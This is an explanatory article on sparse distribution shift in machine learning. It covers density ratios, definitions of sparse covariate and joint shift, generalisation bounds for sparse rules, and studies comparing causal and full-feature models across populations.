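# Sparse distribution shift in machine learning: when only a few inputs change between training and deployment

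## What counts as a sparse shift

Distribution shift is a difference in statistical make-up between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it makes predictions on. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes some ordinary causes. A model that forecasts electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity starts to fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. People who assemble a handwriting dataset throw out illegible samples, which removes some characters more often than others.

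A distribution shift is sparse if it can be explained by changes in a few of the measured inputs, or in a few parts of the process that generates the data, though those changes may be very large. A dense shift affects nearly all of the inputs or parts of the process, usually by a small amount each. Sparse shifts are hard to define because a change in one input can change others, so a useful definition has to separate the inputs that explain the shift from those that changed only because the others did.

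### Distributions, ratios and the two classic assumptions

The source distribution, p, is the distribution of the training data, and the target distribution, q, is the distribution of the data in deployment. Each example consists of d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a label, y. The features are the measured input variables, such as a customer's age or the brightness of a pixel, and the label is the value to predict.

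A marginal distribution describes one variable on its own: 55 percent of customers pay by card. A conditional distribution describes a variable among the examples that share some other value: 90 percent of customers in the north pay by card. The joint distribution gives the frequency of every combination of values, and it factors in either direction:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

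To compare source and target at a single point, divide one by the other. The result is the density ratio:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

If the ratio w is 2 for some kind of example, examples of that kind are twice as common in deployment as in training. Counting each source example w times makes the source data a stand-in for the target data, so the ratio is also called the importance weight. This works only if everything that occurs in the target also occurs, however rarely, in the source, a condition that Tasche (2023) makes explicit in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. For example, reweighting can't add customers from a region that is missing from the training data.

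Deployment data usually arrive without labels, since a lender, for example, does not yet know who will default. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) points out that this makes the general problem impossible to solve, because the labels could change in any way while the features kept exactly the same distribution in source and target, and the features alone would not reveal the change. Any method must therefore assume that something stayed fixed, and two such assumptions have dominated the literature.

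Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the probability of each label given the inputs stays the same, p(y | x) = q(y | x). Tamang and colleagues give the example of training pictures that show dogs on grass and a later picture that shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The pictures look different, but the correct label is still "dog". Because the conditional distributions are equal, they cancel in the density ratio, leaving q(x)/p(x), which depends only on the features. Weighting source examples by this ratio is still the widely adopted remedy, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

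Under label shift, the label frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, p(x | y) = q(x | y). The usual example is an epidemic, in which many more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms as before. The ratio then reduces to q(y)/p(y), which depends only on the label. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) uses the same reduction for numerical labels, such as prices.

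Real shifts may satisfy neither assumption. One way to allow both kinds of shift at once is to let the ratio be any product of a function of the features and a function of the label, w(x, y) = u(x)v(y). *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats covariate shift and label shift as the special cases in which one of the two factors equals 1. However, Tasche shows that with two classes this assumption is compatible with every possible label frequency in the target, whatever the unlabelled features look like, so it isn't enough to determine how common the positive class has become. Sparsity is a different way to let features and labels shift together.

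### Two definitions of sparsity

Let S be a set of at most m features, x_S their values, and x_R the values of all the remaining features. Chen and colleagues define two kinds of sparse shift. Source and target stand in m-sparse covariate shift if the remaining features and the label keep their joint distribution given the features in S:

$$p(x_R,\,y\mid x_S)=q(x_R,\,y\mid x_S)$$

They stand in m-sparse joint shift if the remaining features keep their distribution given the features in S and the label:

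$$p(x_R\mid x_S,\,y)=q(x_R\mid x_S,\,y)$$

The two formulas differ in whether the label's relation to x_S can change. In the first, the label, like the other features, behaves as before once x_S is known. For example, a shop may win many new customers in the north who act as northern customers always did. In the second, the label's relation to x_S may change. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years after training, state and label have shifted jointly, with the rate of departures up in some states and down in others. The other features look the same as before among customers of a given state who left, and among those who stayed.

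Label shift is the case of sparse joint shift in which S is empty, and every m-sparse covariate shift is also an m-sparse joint shift. Chen and colleagues use an example with two binary features to prove that a sparse joint shift can be neither of these. The label is 1 with probability 0.5 in the source and 0.6 in the target. In the source, the first feature is 1 with probability 0.7 when the label is 0 and 0.1 when the label is 1. In the target, that probability is 0.5 for both labels. The second feature is 1 with probability 0.6 when the label is 0 and 0.2 when the label is 1, in both source and target. Only the first feature and the label have shifted, so m = 1. When both features equal 1, the probability that the label is 1 rises from 1/22 in the source to 1/3 in the target, which rules out covariate shift. The first feature's probabilities given the label also change, which rules out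 label shift.

Both definitions have an equivalent form that is often easier to work with. Write the joint distribution in the density ratio as a product, with the shifted variables first:

$$w(x,y)=\frac{q(x_S,y)\;q(x_R\mid x_S,y)}{p(x_S,y)\;p(x_R\mid x_S,y)}=\frac{q(x_S,y)}{p(x_S,y)}$$

The second factors are equal under sparse joint shift, so they cancel, leaving a ratio that depends only on the features in S and the label. Under sparse covariate shift, the same cancellation leaves q(x_S)/p(x_S), which depends only on the features in S. The converse also holds for sparse joint shift. Suppose the ratio is some function g(x_S, y), so that q(x, y) = g(x_S, y) p(x, y). Summing over all values of x_R gives q(x_S, y) = g(x_S, y) p(x_S, y), and dividing the first equation by the second gives the definition of sparse joint shift. Tasche (2023) proves the equivalence in full generality in *Sparse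 Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. The features that account for a shift are therefore the ones the density ratio depends on.

### Why counting changed marginals gives the wrong answer

Suppose a shop records two binary features for each customer. X1 is 1 for a customer in the north and 0 for one in the south. X2 is 1 for a customer who pays by card and 0 otherwise. Northern customers make up 50 percent of the source data and 80 percent of the target data. In both, a northern customer pays by card with probability 0.9 and a southern one with probability 0.2. The label is whether the customer returns within a month, and its probabilities given region and payment method are the same in the source and the target.

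| Region | Payment | Source probability | Target probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Card | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.6 |
| North | Other | 0.05 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| South | Card | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| South | Other | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The share of card payments rose from 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 in the source to 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76 in the target only because the mix of regions changed. Within each region, customers pay by card at the same rate as before. The density ratio is 1.6 for every northern customer and 0.4 for every southern one, whether or not they pay by card, so this is a 1-sparse covariate shift with S = {X1}. An analyst who compares the two datasets column by column would report two changed features, because the region shifts by 30 percentage points and card payments by 21.

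Payment cannot take the place of region either. The northern share among card payers rose from about 82 percent (0.45/0.55) to about 95 percent (0.72/0.76), so X1 given X2 did change. Reweighting the source customers until card payments reach 76 percent raises the northern share only to about 65 percent, not to the target's 80 percent. Reweighting by region reproduces the whole target table, including card payments. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Entropic Projection Alignment* to define the features responsible for a sparse shift as the smallest set for which reweighting the source on those features (and on the label, in the joint case) yields the target exactly.

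Marginals can also mislead in the other direction. Chen and colleagues simulate a new variant of COVID-19 in a dataset of test results. Source and target contain the same mix of young and old people. The positive rate is 40 percent in both age groups in the source, but in the target it is 80 percent among the old and 50 percent among the young. Positive cases are therefore more common in the target, as are the features associated with a positive test, so the marginal distributions of most other features change. Age is the only feature in the shift set, even though its marginal distribution stays the same.

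Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, describe a case in which the label's marginal distribution also stays the same. In the source population, 20 percent of people aged 40 or under and 40 percent of older people have a disease. In the target population, the figures are 10 and 50 percent. With the two age groups equally large, the overall rate is 30 percent in both populations. Because neither the age distribution nor the frequency of the disease has changed, a method that checks for label shift detects nothing to correct, even though the risk has halved for the younger group and risen by a quarter for the older group.

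### The smallest set, and the larger ones that also fit

Tasche proves that if sparse joint shift holds for one set of features, it also holds for every larger set. This follows from the density-ratio form, because a ratio that depends only on region and label is also a function of region, payment and label. The same argument applies to sparse covariate shift. The set of all features satisfies the definition of sparse joint shift for any source and target, because there are no other features to constrain.

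The shift set must be the smallest set of features that accounts for the change under the definition in use. Otherwise, every shift would count as a shift in all features. In the shop example, {X1, X2} meets the definition as well as {X1} does, and only the size requirement excludes payment (X2).

The smallest set may not be unique. If a table records region as both a name and a code, and the ratio depends only on region, then each column alone is a shift set of size one. Near-copies are more common in practice, and with finite data they cause much the same problem. Amoukou and colleagues assume uniqueness in their result, which is reasonable for a theorem but can fail in a table with many redundant columns.

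Tasche also works out how sparse covariate shift relates to the classic kind. Under a rank condition, he shows, sparse covariate shift amounts to ordinary covariate shift plus one further invariance, that the remaining features keep their distribution given the features in S:

$$p(x_R\mid x_S)=q(x_R\mid x_S)$$

This follows directly from the formula that Chen and colleagues give. Summing that formula over all labels gives the invariance just stated, and dividing the formula by that sum gives p(y | x) = q(y | x), which is covariate shift. This derivation needs no rank condition.

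The condition is needed for a companion result, that a sparse joint shift with the same invariance is also a sparse covariate shift. Roughly, it requires that among examples with identical values of x_S, the remaining features still help to tell the labels apart. Suppose instead that payment doesn't help predict who returns to the shop once the region is known. Then the share of customers who return could fall sharply in the north without changing the distribution of the features. The shift would be a sparse joint shift and the invariance would hold, but it would not be a covariate shift, because the probability of the label given the features would have changed.

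The invariance is attractive because checking it requires no labels. The shop can tell from its records alone whether northern customers still pay by card nine times out of ten. But the features can satisfy the invariance, just as they would under a sparse shift, even when the rule that links them to the label has changed. Tasche constructs a target distribution in which the invariance holds but the probability of one label, given the features, is the square of its original value, so neither covariate shift nor, in general, sparse joint shift holds.

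### Sparsity depends on the coordinates

Every statement so far counts features, and that count depends on how the data are represented. Suppose two independent features each have a standard normal distribution in the source, and in the target the mean of the first moves from 0 to 2 while nothing else changes. The density ratio is exp(2x₁ − 2), which involves only x₁, so the shift set has one member. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same data are recorded as u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Since x₁ = (u + v)/√2, the ratio becomes exp(√2(u + v) − 2), which depends on both new features, so the shift set now has two members.

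The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose the mean of one of 100 independent standard normal features shifts by 2, and we rotate the axes so that the direction of the change lies at an equal angle to all 100 new axes. Each new feature then shifts by 2/√100 = 0.2 standard deviations. The large change in one feature now looks like a dense shift, with a small change in every feature, although the distances between data points are the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the source, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is 2 in both descriptions.

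Tasche's definition of sparse joint shift allows any function T(x) of the features in place of a subset of columns, and requires that the features keep their distribution given T(x) and the label. One of his examples is the length of the feature vector, √(x₁² + … + x_d²), which is a single number but involves every column. In a more practical example, T(x) gives a patient's age group and gender. The accuracy of a test for an infection may differ between two populations overall but stay the same within each combination of age group and gender.

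This freedom needs limits. Under covariate shift, the density ratio can be computed from the features, so we can let T be the ratio itself. The ratio then depends on T alone, and by the equivalence above, every covariate shift, however diffuse, becomes a shift in one function of the features. Calling a change sparse therefore has content only if the analyst fixes the list of candidate features before seeing the change, and it is useful only if those features mean something. Columns such as age, region or income meet the second condition more easily than individual pixels, which is why Amoukou and colleagues restrict their method to tabular data. Other researchers instead count the causal mechanisms that changed, where a mechanism is the conditional distribution that produces a variable from its direct causes. In the shop, the only mechanism that changed is the one that determines where customers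 come from.

### Number, size and effect

"Sparse" describes how many features shift, regardless of how far they move. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk note that in sparse joint shift, it means that the shifted features are far fewer than the rest. If the northern share of the shop's customers had gone from 50 to 51 percent, or from 50 to 99 percent, the shift set would be {X1} both times. The size of the shift affects the values of the density ratio. At 51 percent, every weight is close to 1. At 99 percent, each southern customer in the source has a weight of 0.02, and conclusions about the target depend almost entirely on the northern half of the data. In the normal example, the ratio exp(2x₁ − 2) grows without limit as x₁ increases, so a few extreme source examples can carry most of the weight. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* observes that much existing work assumes either that the ratio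 has an upper bound or that the analyst knows it exactly.

The number of inputs that change and the size of the change do not determine how a shift affects a model. In the earlier example, the share of northern customers rises from 50 to 80 percent, and customers within each region behave as before. If a model errs on 5 percent of northern customers and 20 percent of southern ones, those rates stay the same in the target. Its overall error rate therefore falls from 12.5 percent in the source to 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percent in the target. The same shift raises the error from 12.5 to 17 percent for a second model with the two rates swapped, and leaves it unchanged for a model that errs equally often in both regions.

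In that example, the correct prediction for any customer never changes. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk show that this holds whenever only the marginal distribution of the features in S changes, so they consider this case of minor interest for classification, though the swapped error rates show that it can still reduce accuracy. When the relation between the label and the features in S changes, the correct prediction can change too. In their disease example, an accurate source model might give a patient a 0.6 probability of illness. Correcting this for the target means multiplying it by the ratio of the new disease rate to the old in the patient's age group, doing the same for the probability of health with the rates of health, and rescaling so that the two sum to 1. For an older patient, the factors are 0.5/0.4 for illness and 0.5/0.6 for health, and the probability of illness rises to about 0.69.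 For a younger patient, they are 0.1/0.2 and 0.9/0.8, and the probability falls to 0.4, so a model that still reports 0.6 gives the wrong diagnosis.

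## When a model survives a change in a few features: the theory

### The same shift, two linear models

The effect of a shift depends on what the model does with the features that moved, and a linear model makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a model computes a score from 100 features, s = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀, and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. If deployment adds an amount aᵢ to each feature, the score changes by

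$$\Delta s=\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i a_i$$

Suppose there are two models with 100 features each. One has a weight of 0.1 on every feature, and the other has a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest. Both sets of weights have length 1, where length means the square root of the sum of squares. A sparse shift of length 3 can move a single feature by 3. A dense shift of the same length, spread evenly, moves every feature by 0.3, since √(100 × 0.3²) = 3.

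| Shift of length 3 | Change in score, equal weights | Change in score, all weight on one feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature moves by 3 | 0.3 | 3 if the model uses that feature, otherwise 0 |
| Every feature moves by 0.3, in the direction of its weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Every feature moves by 0.3, with random signs | typically about 0.3 | 0.3, up or down |

With random signs, the change in the equal-weight score is a sum of 100 terms, each +0.03 or −0.03. Most of them cancel, so the typical change is √100 × 0.03 = 0.3. If the features are independent and standard normal in the source, both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and both models classify half of the source examples as positive. A change of 0.3 raises that share to 62 percent, and a change of 3 raises it to 99.9 percent.

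A shift of length 3 can change either model's score by at most 3, the length of the shift times the length of the weight vector. The equal-weight model reaches that limit only under a dense shift parallel to its weights, and the one-feature model only under a sparse shift in the feature it uses. If a sparse shift changes one of the 100 features at random, the equal-weight model's score always changes by 0.3, while the one-feature model's score changes by 3 one time in a hundred and otherwise stays the same. The mean squared change is 0.09 for both models.

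The effect of a sparse shift depends on the overlap between the shift set and the features the model uses. But when features depend on each other, a feature outside the shift set can change too. In the shop example, only region is in the shift set, yet card payments rise from 55 to 76 percent. A model that uses only payment is affected by that change, whatever caused it. A change in the score is a mistake only if the correct answer stays the same. If positive cases become more common as the first feature rises, the one-feature model's score should change with it. A theory therefore has to consider the features that determine the correct answer as well as those that determine the prediction.

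### Red pixels and grue emeralds

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) build such a theory in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They begin with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel always happens to be red, and is then given a photo where that pixel is yellow. We expect the classifier to still work, but the training data don't guarantee it. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let z be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rule x fits every training photo, but so does x XOR z, which equals 1 when exactly one of x and z is 1. When the pixel is yellow, the second rule labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat. A neural network can represent both rules about equally easily.

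The same difficulty appears in a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In it, "grue" means green until some future date T and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. The usual reply is that grue is needlessly complicated. Goodman answered that people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until T, then green) would find green complicated, because they could define it only by mentioning the date.

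Aaronson and colleagues reply by counting the features each rule uses. In their version, an object has two features, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The task is to predict whether the object is green. The green rule is f(t, e) = e, which uses one feature. The grue rule equals e before T and 1 − e afterwards, so it uses both. A learner that prefers sparse hypotheses, meaning rules that depend on only a few of the features, picks the green rule.

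This reply takes the list of features as given. Aaronson and colleagues explicitly assume that the world reaches a learner already divided into distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels. Goodman could still object to the list. If we replace e with a feature e′ that equals e before T and 1 − e afterwards, the grue rule uses only e′, while the green rule needs both t and e′. Counting features therefore settles the puzzle only for someone who already has reasons to prefer e to e′. Similarly, a shift is sparse only relative to a list of features chosen in advance.

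### A guarantee for sparse rules

Learning theory measures how flexible a class of rules is by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules that compare a single number with a threshold, in either direction, have VC dimension 2 because they can produce all four labellings of two points but not all eight labellings of three. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that if the true rule belongs to the class, a number of training examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε is enough for every rule in the class that fits them perfectly to have an error of at most ε. Their theorem assumes that source and target are the same.

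Aaronson and colleagues extend it to targets that differ from the source. Let f be the true rule and h the learned one, each using at most k of the n features, and let A be the set of features that f or h uses, so that A has at most 2k members. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules once the k features are fixed. Their Theorem 3 requires

$$m\ge C\,\frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

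training examples, where C is a constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse rule h that fits all of them has an error of at most ε on the source, and also on every target that has the same joint distribution of the features in A. The target may differ from the source in any way at all on the other features.

Whether h and f disagree on an example depends only on the features in A. If those features have the same joint distribution in source and target, disagreement is equally likely in both, so the target error equals the source error. The classic theorem then bounds the source error. The only added difficulty is that the learner doesn't know in advance which k features to use, so it has to search over every choice of them. Aaronson and colleagues show that this search raises the VC dimension from d to at most 4d + 10k ln n. For single-feature threshold rules, this bound is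 about 77 with 1,000 features and about 146 with a million, so it grows slowly as irrelevant features are added.

The guarantee can fail even when source and target agree on the features the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the red pixel. The true rule is f(x) = x₁, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. The rule x₁ XOR x₂ fits the training data perfectly. If x₂ is 1 in every target example, this rule is always wrong, although the distribution of x₁ has not changed. The guarantee fails because the learned rule uses x₂, which puts x₂ in A, and the distribution of x₂ has changed.

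Limiting k to 1 would exclude the XOR rule in this case, but not a rule that uses a feature merely correlated with the right one. Suppose the label equals x₁, and x₁ and x₂ each equal 1 half the time. They always agree in the source and always disagree in the target. The rule h(x) = x₂ then fits the source perfectly and is wrong on every target example. Sparsity gives no reason to prefer x₁ to x₂, since each rule uses one feature. Each feature has the same distribution in the source and the target. Only their joint distribution changes, which is why the theorem has to require agreement on the joint distribution of A.

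The example also shows a limit on what an analyst can check before deployment. The analyst knows which features the learned rule uses and can compare their source and target distributions without labels. Here, that comparison would cover only x₂ and find no change. The full condition involves the features of the true rule, which the analyst doesn't know.

### When source and target only roughly agree

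Exact agreement on A is rare outside of examples. Theorem 4 replaces it with a limit on how much more common any sizeable group of examples can become. For a threshold ε, let

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\;q_A(E)\ge\epsilon}\frac{p_A(E)}{q_A(E)}$$

where E ranges over all groups of examples, defined by the features in A, that make up at least a share ε of the target. If ρ(ε) is at least some number r, then a group that makes up a share ε of the target makes up at least rε of the source. So a rule that is wrong on a share ε of the target must be wrong on at least rε of the source. Training until the source error is below rε is therefore enough, and the required number of examples is the one in Theorem 3 with rε in place of ε.

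In the shop, northern customers rose from 50 to 80 percent. If the learned and true rules use only region, the smallest ratio, r, is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the guarantee requires about 1/0.625 = 1.6 times as many training examples. The guarantee requires far more examples if the rules use a feature that has a standard normal distribution in the source and whose mean moves from 0 to 2. At ε = 0.05, the worst group is the top 5 percent of target values, which lie above about 3.64. Only about 0.013 percent of source values are that high, so r is about 0.0027 and the guarantee requires roughly 370 times as many examples. A moderate shift in a single feature can therefore make the bound useless in practice if the rules use that feature. Shifts in unused features do not affect the bound, however large they are.

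If a feature in A takes an entirely new value in the target, such as the yellow pixel, r can be zero, and then no amount of source data helps. Comparing source and target on all features at once would nearly always cause this problem, because real deployment data almost always contain some combination of values that never occurred in training. Comparing them only on the features in A can keep r above zero.

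### Rules that use few directions

Rotating the axes can make a sparse rule depend on many features, just as it can make a sparse shift look dense. Aaronson and colleagues raise this as a practical problem because the first layer of a neural network often applies an arbitrary linear transformation to its inputs.

They fix this by counting directions. A k-subspace junta is a rule of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W is a matrix with k rows and g is any function of the k resulting numbers. (In theoretical computer science, a "junta" is a function that depends on few of its inputs.) The set A becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of the learned rule's W and the true rule's W. The guarantee holds if source and target agree, exactly or roughly, on the projection of the data onto that subspace, however much they differ in perpendicular directions.

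By this count the two linear models from the start of the section are equally sparse, because each depends on one direction, that of its weights. The three shifts harmed the models to different degrees because the shifts had different components along those directions. A shift perpendicular to a model's weights would change neither its score nor its predictions, even if the shift moved all 100 features.

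The VC dimension is much higher for directions than for features, because there are only finitely many ways to choose k features from n but infinitely many directions. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of n features with a threshold has VC dimension n + 1. With 1,000 features that is 1,001, compared with about 77 for thresholds on a single unknown feature. The VC dimension can even be infinite when g is a single fixed function. Aaronson and colleagues show this with a square wave that alternates between 0 and 1 on successive unit intervals. They place points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along one axis, and choose a direction whose angle encodes any desired labels as binary digits. Each doubling of the distance moves the next digit into the position that determines the output.

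To rule out such cases they restrict g to combinations of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ, a class that includes classifiers built from neural networks with piecewise polynomial activation functions. The VC dimension is then at most

$$2\left(kn+t\binom{k+\ell}{\ell}\right)\log\big(12t(\ell+1)\big)$$

which grows in proportion to n, and they show that this growth is unavoidable. The result says how much data is enough, and leaves finding the relevant subspace as an open problem. It also does nothing about the recoding of e as e′, which isn't a rotation.

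### When no rule is perfect

All of these guarantees assume that some rule in the class predicts every label correctly. Incomes and diagnoses are not like that, so Aaronson and colleagues add a version for arbitrary labels. Let opt be the lowest source error of any rule in the class. Let λ be the lowest possible sum of source error and target error for a single rule, and let f* be the rule that achieves it. With A now defined by h and f*, and with enough training examples, the rule h with the lowest training error satisfies

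$$\mathrm{err}_q(h)\le\frac{\mathrm{opt}+\lambda}{r}+\epsilon$$

The number of examples now grows with 1/(r²ε²). If opt is 5 percent, λ is 12 percent and source and target agree exactly on A, the target error is at most 17 percent plus ε. If r is 0.625, as with region in the shop, the limit rises to about 27 percent.

The term λ covers changes in the relation between features and label, which the earlier theorems exclude. If every label flips between source and target while the features keep their distribution, any rule that is right on a source example is wrong on the same example in the target. Every rule's source and target errors then add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes λ as a term that nobody can estimate, and adds that even zero divergence between the two input distributions may not be enough for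 adaptation to work.

λ comes from older work. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for a model that moves from one distribution to another. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it reads

$$\mathrm{err}_q(h)\le\mathrm{err}_p(h)+\tfrac12\,d(p,q)+\lambda$$

$$d(p,q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\Pr_p[h\neq h']-\Pr_q[h\neq h']\Big|$$

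The divergence d measures the largest change between source and target in how often two rules in the class ℋ disagree. Ben-David and colleagues introduced it to replace total variation distance, which compares the probabilities of all possible events. Total variation distance cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution, and it includes differences that no rule in the class could exploit. The divergence d can be estimated from unlabelled data. A closely related version can be calculated from the error of a classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples.

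This bound is uninformative in the red pixel example. Let h be x and h′ be x XOR z. They never disagree in the source, where every pixel is red, and always disagree in a target where every pixel is yellow. The divergence is therefore 2, and half of it is 1, so the upper bound on the error is at least 1. Aaronson and colleagues object that such bounds become vacuous even where generalisation is plainly easy. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to distance-based guarantees when a shift is large but constrained by some structure.

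Both proofs split the target error of h into the target error of f* and the rate at which h and f* disagree in the target. Ben-David and colleagues bound that rate using the worst pair of rules in the class. Aaronson and colleagues keep the actual pair, h and f*, and require only that source and target resemble each other on the features those two rules use. The older divergence would also be unaffected by the top-left pixel if an analyst had excluded every rule that uses it. Under the newer theorem, the learner can choose the features after seeing the training data, which adds only the k log n term. However, the newer theorem's condition depends on which features f* uses, and f* is unknown, whereas the older divergence doesn't require this knowledge.

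### From California to Texas

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on real data from the 2024 American Community Survey. They trained on Californians and tested on Texans, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They kept only people in California's 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 Californians and 58,797 Texans.

The data had 29 original features. One-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, turned these into 711 columns. Of these, 287 came from features that the standard version of the income task uses, and the rest served as potential distractions. The model was logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A strong penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and weakening it lets more columns in. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty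 strengths, each with five random splits of the California data into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Nine of the 17 settings show the pattern:

| Nonzero coefficients (mean) | California validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8245 | 0.8172 |
| 42 | 0.8629 | 0.8544 |
| 102 | 0.8754 | 0.8681 |
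| 311 | 0.8772 | 0.8654 |
| 449 | 0.8773 | 0.8624 |
| 604 | 0.8772 | 0.8542 |
| 672 | 0.8767 | 0.8289 |
| 701 | 0.8765 | 0.7900 |
| 702 | 0.8763 | 0.7729 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 0.868 with about 102 columns and falls to 0.773 with about 702, lower than with only eight. Validation accuracy in California barely changes over the same range. From 311 columns upwards it varies by 0.001, less than its standard deviation of about 0.002 across the five splits, so the loss of nearly ten percentage points in Texas can't be detected from the source data.

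Most of that loss occurs between 604 and 702 columns, where accuracy in Texas falls 8.1 points, compared with 1.4 points between 102 and 604. The last reduction in the penalty adds about one column on average but lowers accuracy by 1.7 points. The number of columns can't explain that drop, so the size of the coefficients probably matters too, since a weaker penalty also lets existing coefficients grow. Someone who chose the penalty by validation accuracy in California would have picked the setting with 449 columns and lost only about 0.6 points against the best result in Texas. The risk is in choosing a nearly unpenalised model, because its validation score barely differs from those of the others.

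Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each column's distribution differs between the two states. The largest difference among the columns the model uses rises at around 100 nonzero coefficients, about where accuracy in Texas starts to fall. They describe this only as an association. Their theorems concern the joint distribution of the features that the learned and true rules use. The experiment doesn't verify the theorems' condition, because it compares columns one at a time and nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

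Some of the drop in the densest models could come from the encoding. Aaronson and colleagues one-hot encoded each state separately, then matched Texas to California's columns by dropping categories that occur only in Texas and filling the columns for categories that occur only in California with zeros. A Texan in a dropped category therefore has zeros in every column for that feature, a pattern that may never occur in California. Suppose a weakly penalised model adds about 1 to every Californian's score through one feature's columns and subtracts 1 through its constant term. A Texan with zeros in all those columns gets only the subtraction, so their score is about 1 too low. This mechanism resembles the yellow pixel more than any difference between the two labour markets.

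### Tasks where using every feature wins

A much larger set of experiments seems to suggest the opposite. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use a few selected features with models that use all the features, on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They selected features for their causal role because, in theory, a cause should keep its effect in a new setting. For each task, they chose a strict set of features that almost certainly influence the label and a broader set of "arguably causal" features that plausibly do.

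In the income task, for example, Nastl and Hardt trained on most regions of the United States and held out New England. The strict set contains 4 of the 23 features: age, gender, race and place of birth. The broader set contains 15, including education, occupation and working hours, which can influence income but may also be influenced by it. In a task that predicts death in hospital, the strict set contains 5 of 7,491 features. For the main comparison, they trained 42,000 models, using methods ranging from tree ensembles to neural networks, and tuned them on source data only.

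The models with all features had the highest accuracy in both source and target in all 16 tasks, within error bars, and models with the broad causal set were more accurate than those with the strict set. In seven tasks, accuracy also dropped significantly less from source to target with all features than with the strict set. The strict set had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where its models simply predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks that contained features caused by the label, such as heart disease in a model that predicts diabetes, adding these features to the causal ones improved target accuracy. Algorithms designed to learn invariant relationships from several source populations did no better than ordinary models trained on the broad set.

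Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what this implies about causes. They re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps and found that many of the features classified as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the label had changed most. For many of the other features, that relation had hardly changed. A true cause's relation to the label should stay stable if there are no hidden influences, so they conclude that either features were wrongly classified as causal or unmeasured variables are interfering. They think the models with all features did better because they could use stable features that the causal sets left out.

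They support this with simulated data in which the label is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where x is a cause, r is a list of non-causal features, and s is 1 in the source. A linear model that uses all the features predicts better in the target when s stays at 1, but a model that uses only x predicts better when s becomes −1. If x and r are independent with mean zero, we can calculate the value of s at which the two models do equally well. Let V be the variance of b·r. Beyond the noise, the mean squared error in the target is (1 − s)²V for the full model and s²V for the causal model. The full model is better whenever s is above 1/2, so dropping the non-causal features helps only if they lose more than half of their effect. Nastl and Hardt reach a similar conclusion in their own simulations, where causal features did better only under a strong shift.

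Discarding every feature that might shift can make a model less accurate, because some of those features don't shift. Kostin and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts skin cancer in two groups of patients. A model that uses only the causes of the disease remains valid in both groups. If one of the symptoms also behaves the same way in both groups, a model that adds it is equally valid and can be more accurate.

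Nastl and Hardt's explanation fits the definitions of sparse shift. If every population is a positive reweighting of every other, the best possible classifier for one is the best for all of them, so it makes sense to approximate it using all the available features. This holds under covariate shift, sparse or dense, provided that source and target contain the same kinds of example. The argument fails when the relation between features and label changes, or when the target contains values that never occurred in training, as with the red pixel.

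The two studies also compare different things. Aaronson and colleagues let the penalty keep whichever columns predict best, and their best model has about 102 columns, which could cover most of the 29 original features. Nastl and Hardt's strict sets leave out strong predictors such as occupation. Their result covers many natural shifts and is good evidence against discarding features just because they aren't causes, but it is weaker evidence about a penalty that drops only features of little use. The census experiment shows that a model with too many weakly supported coefficients can fail on a new population with no sign of this in the source data, but it covers only one pair of states and one kind of model.

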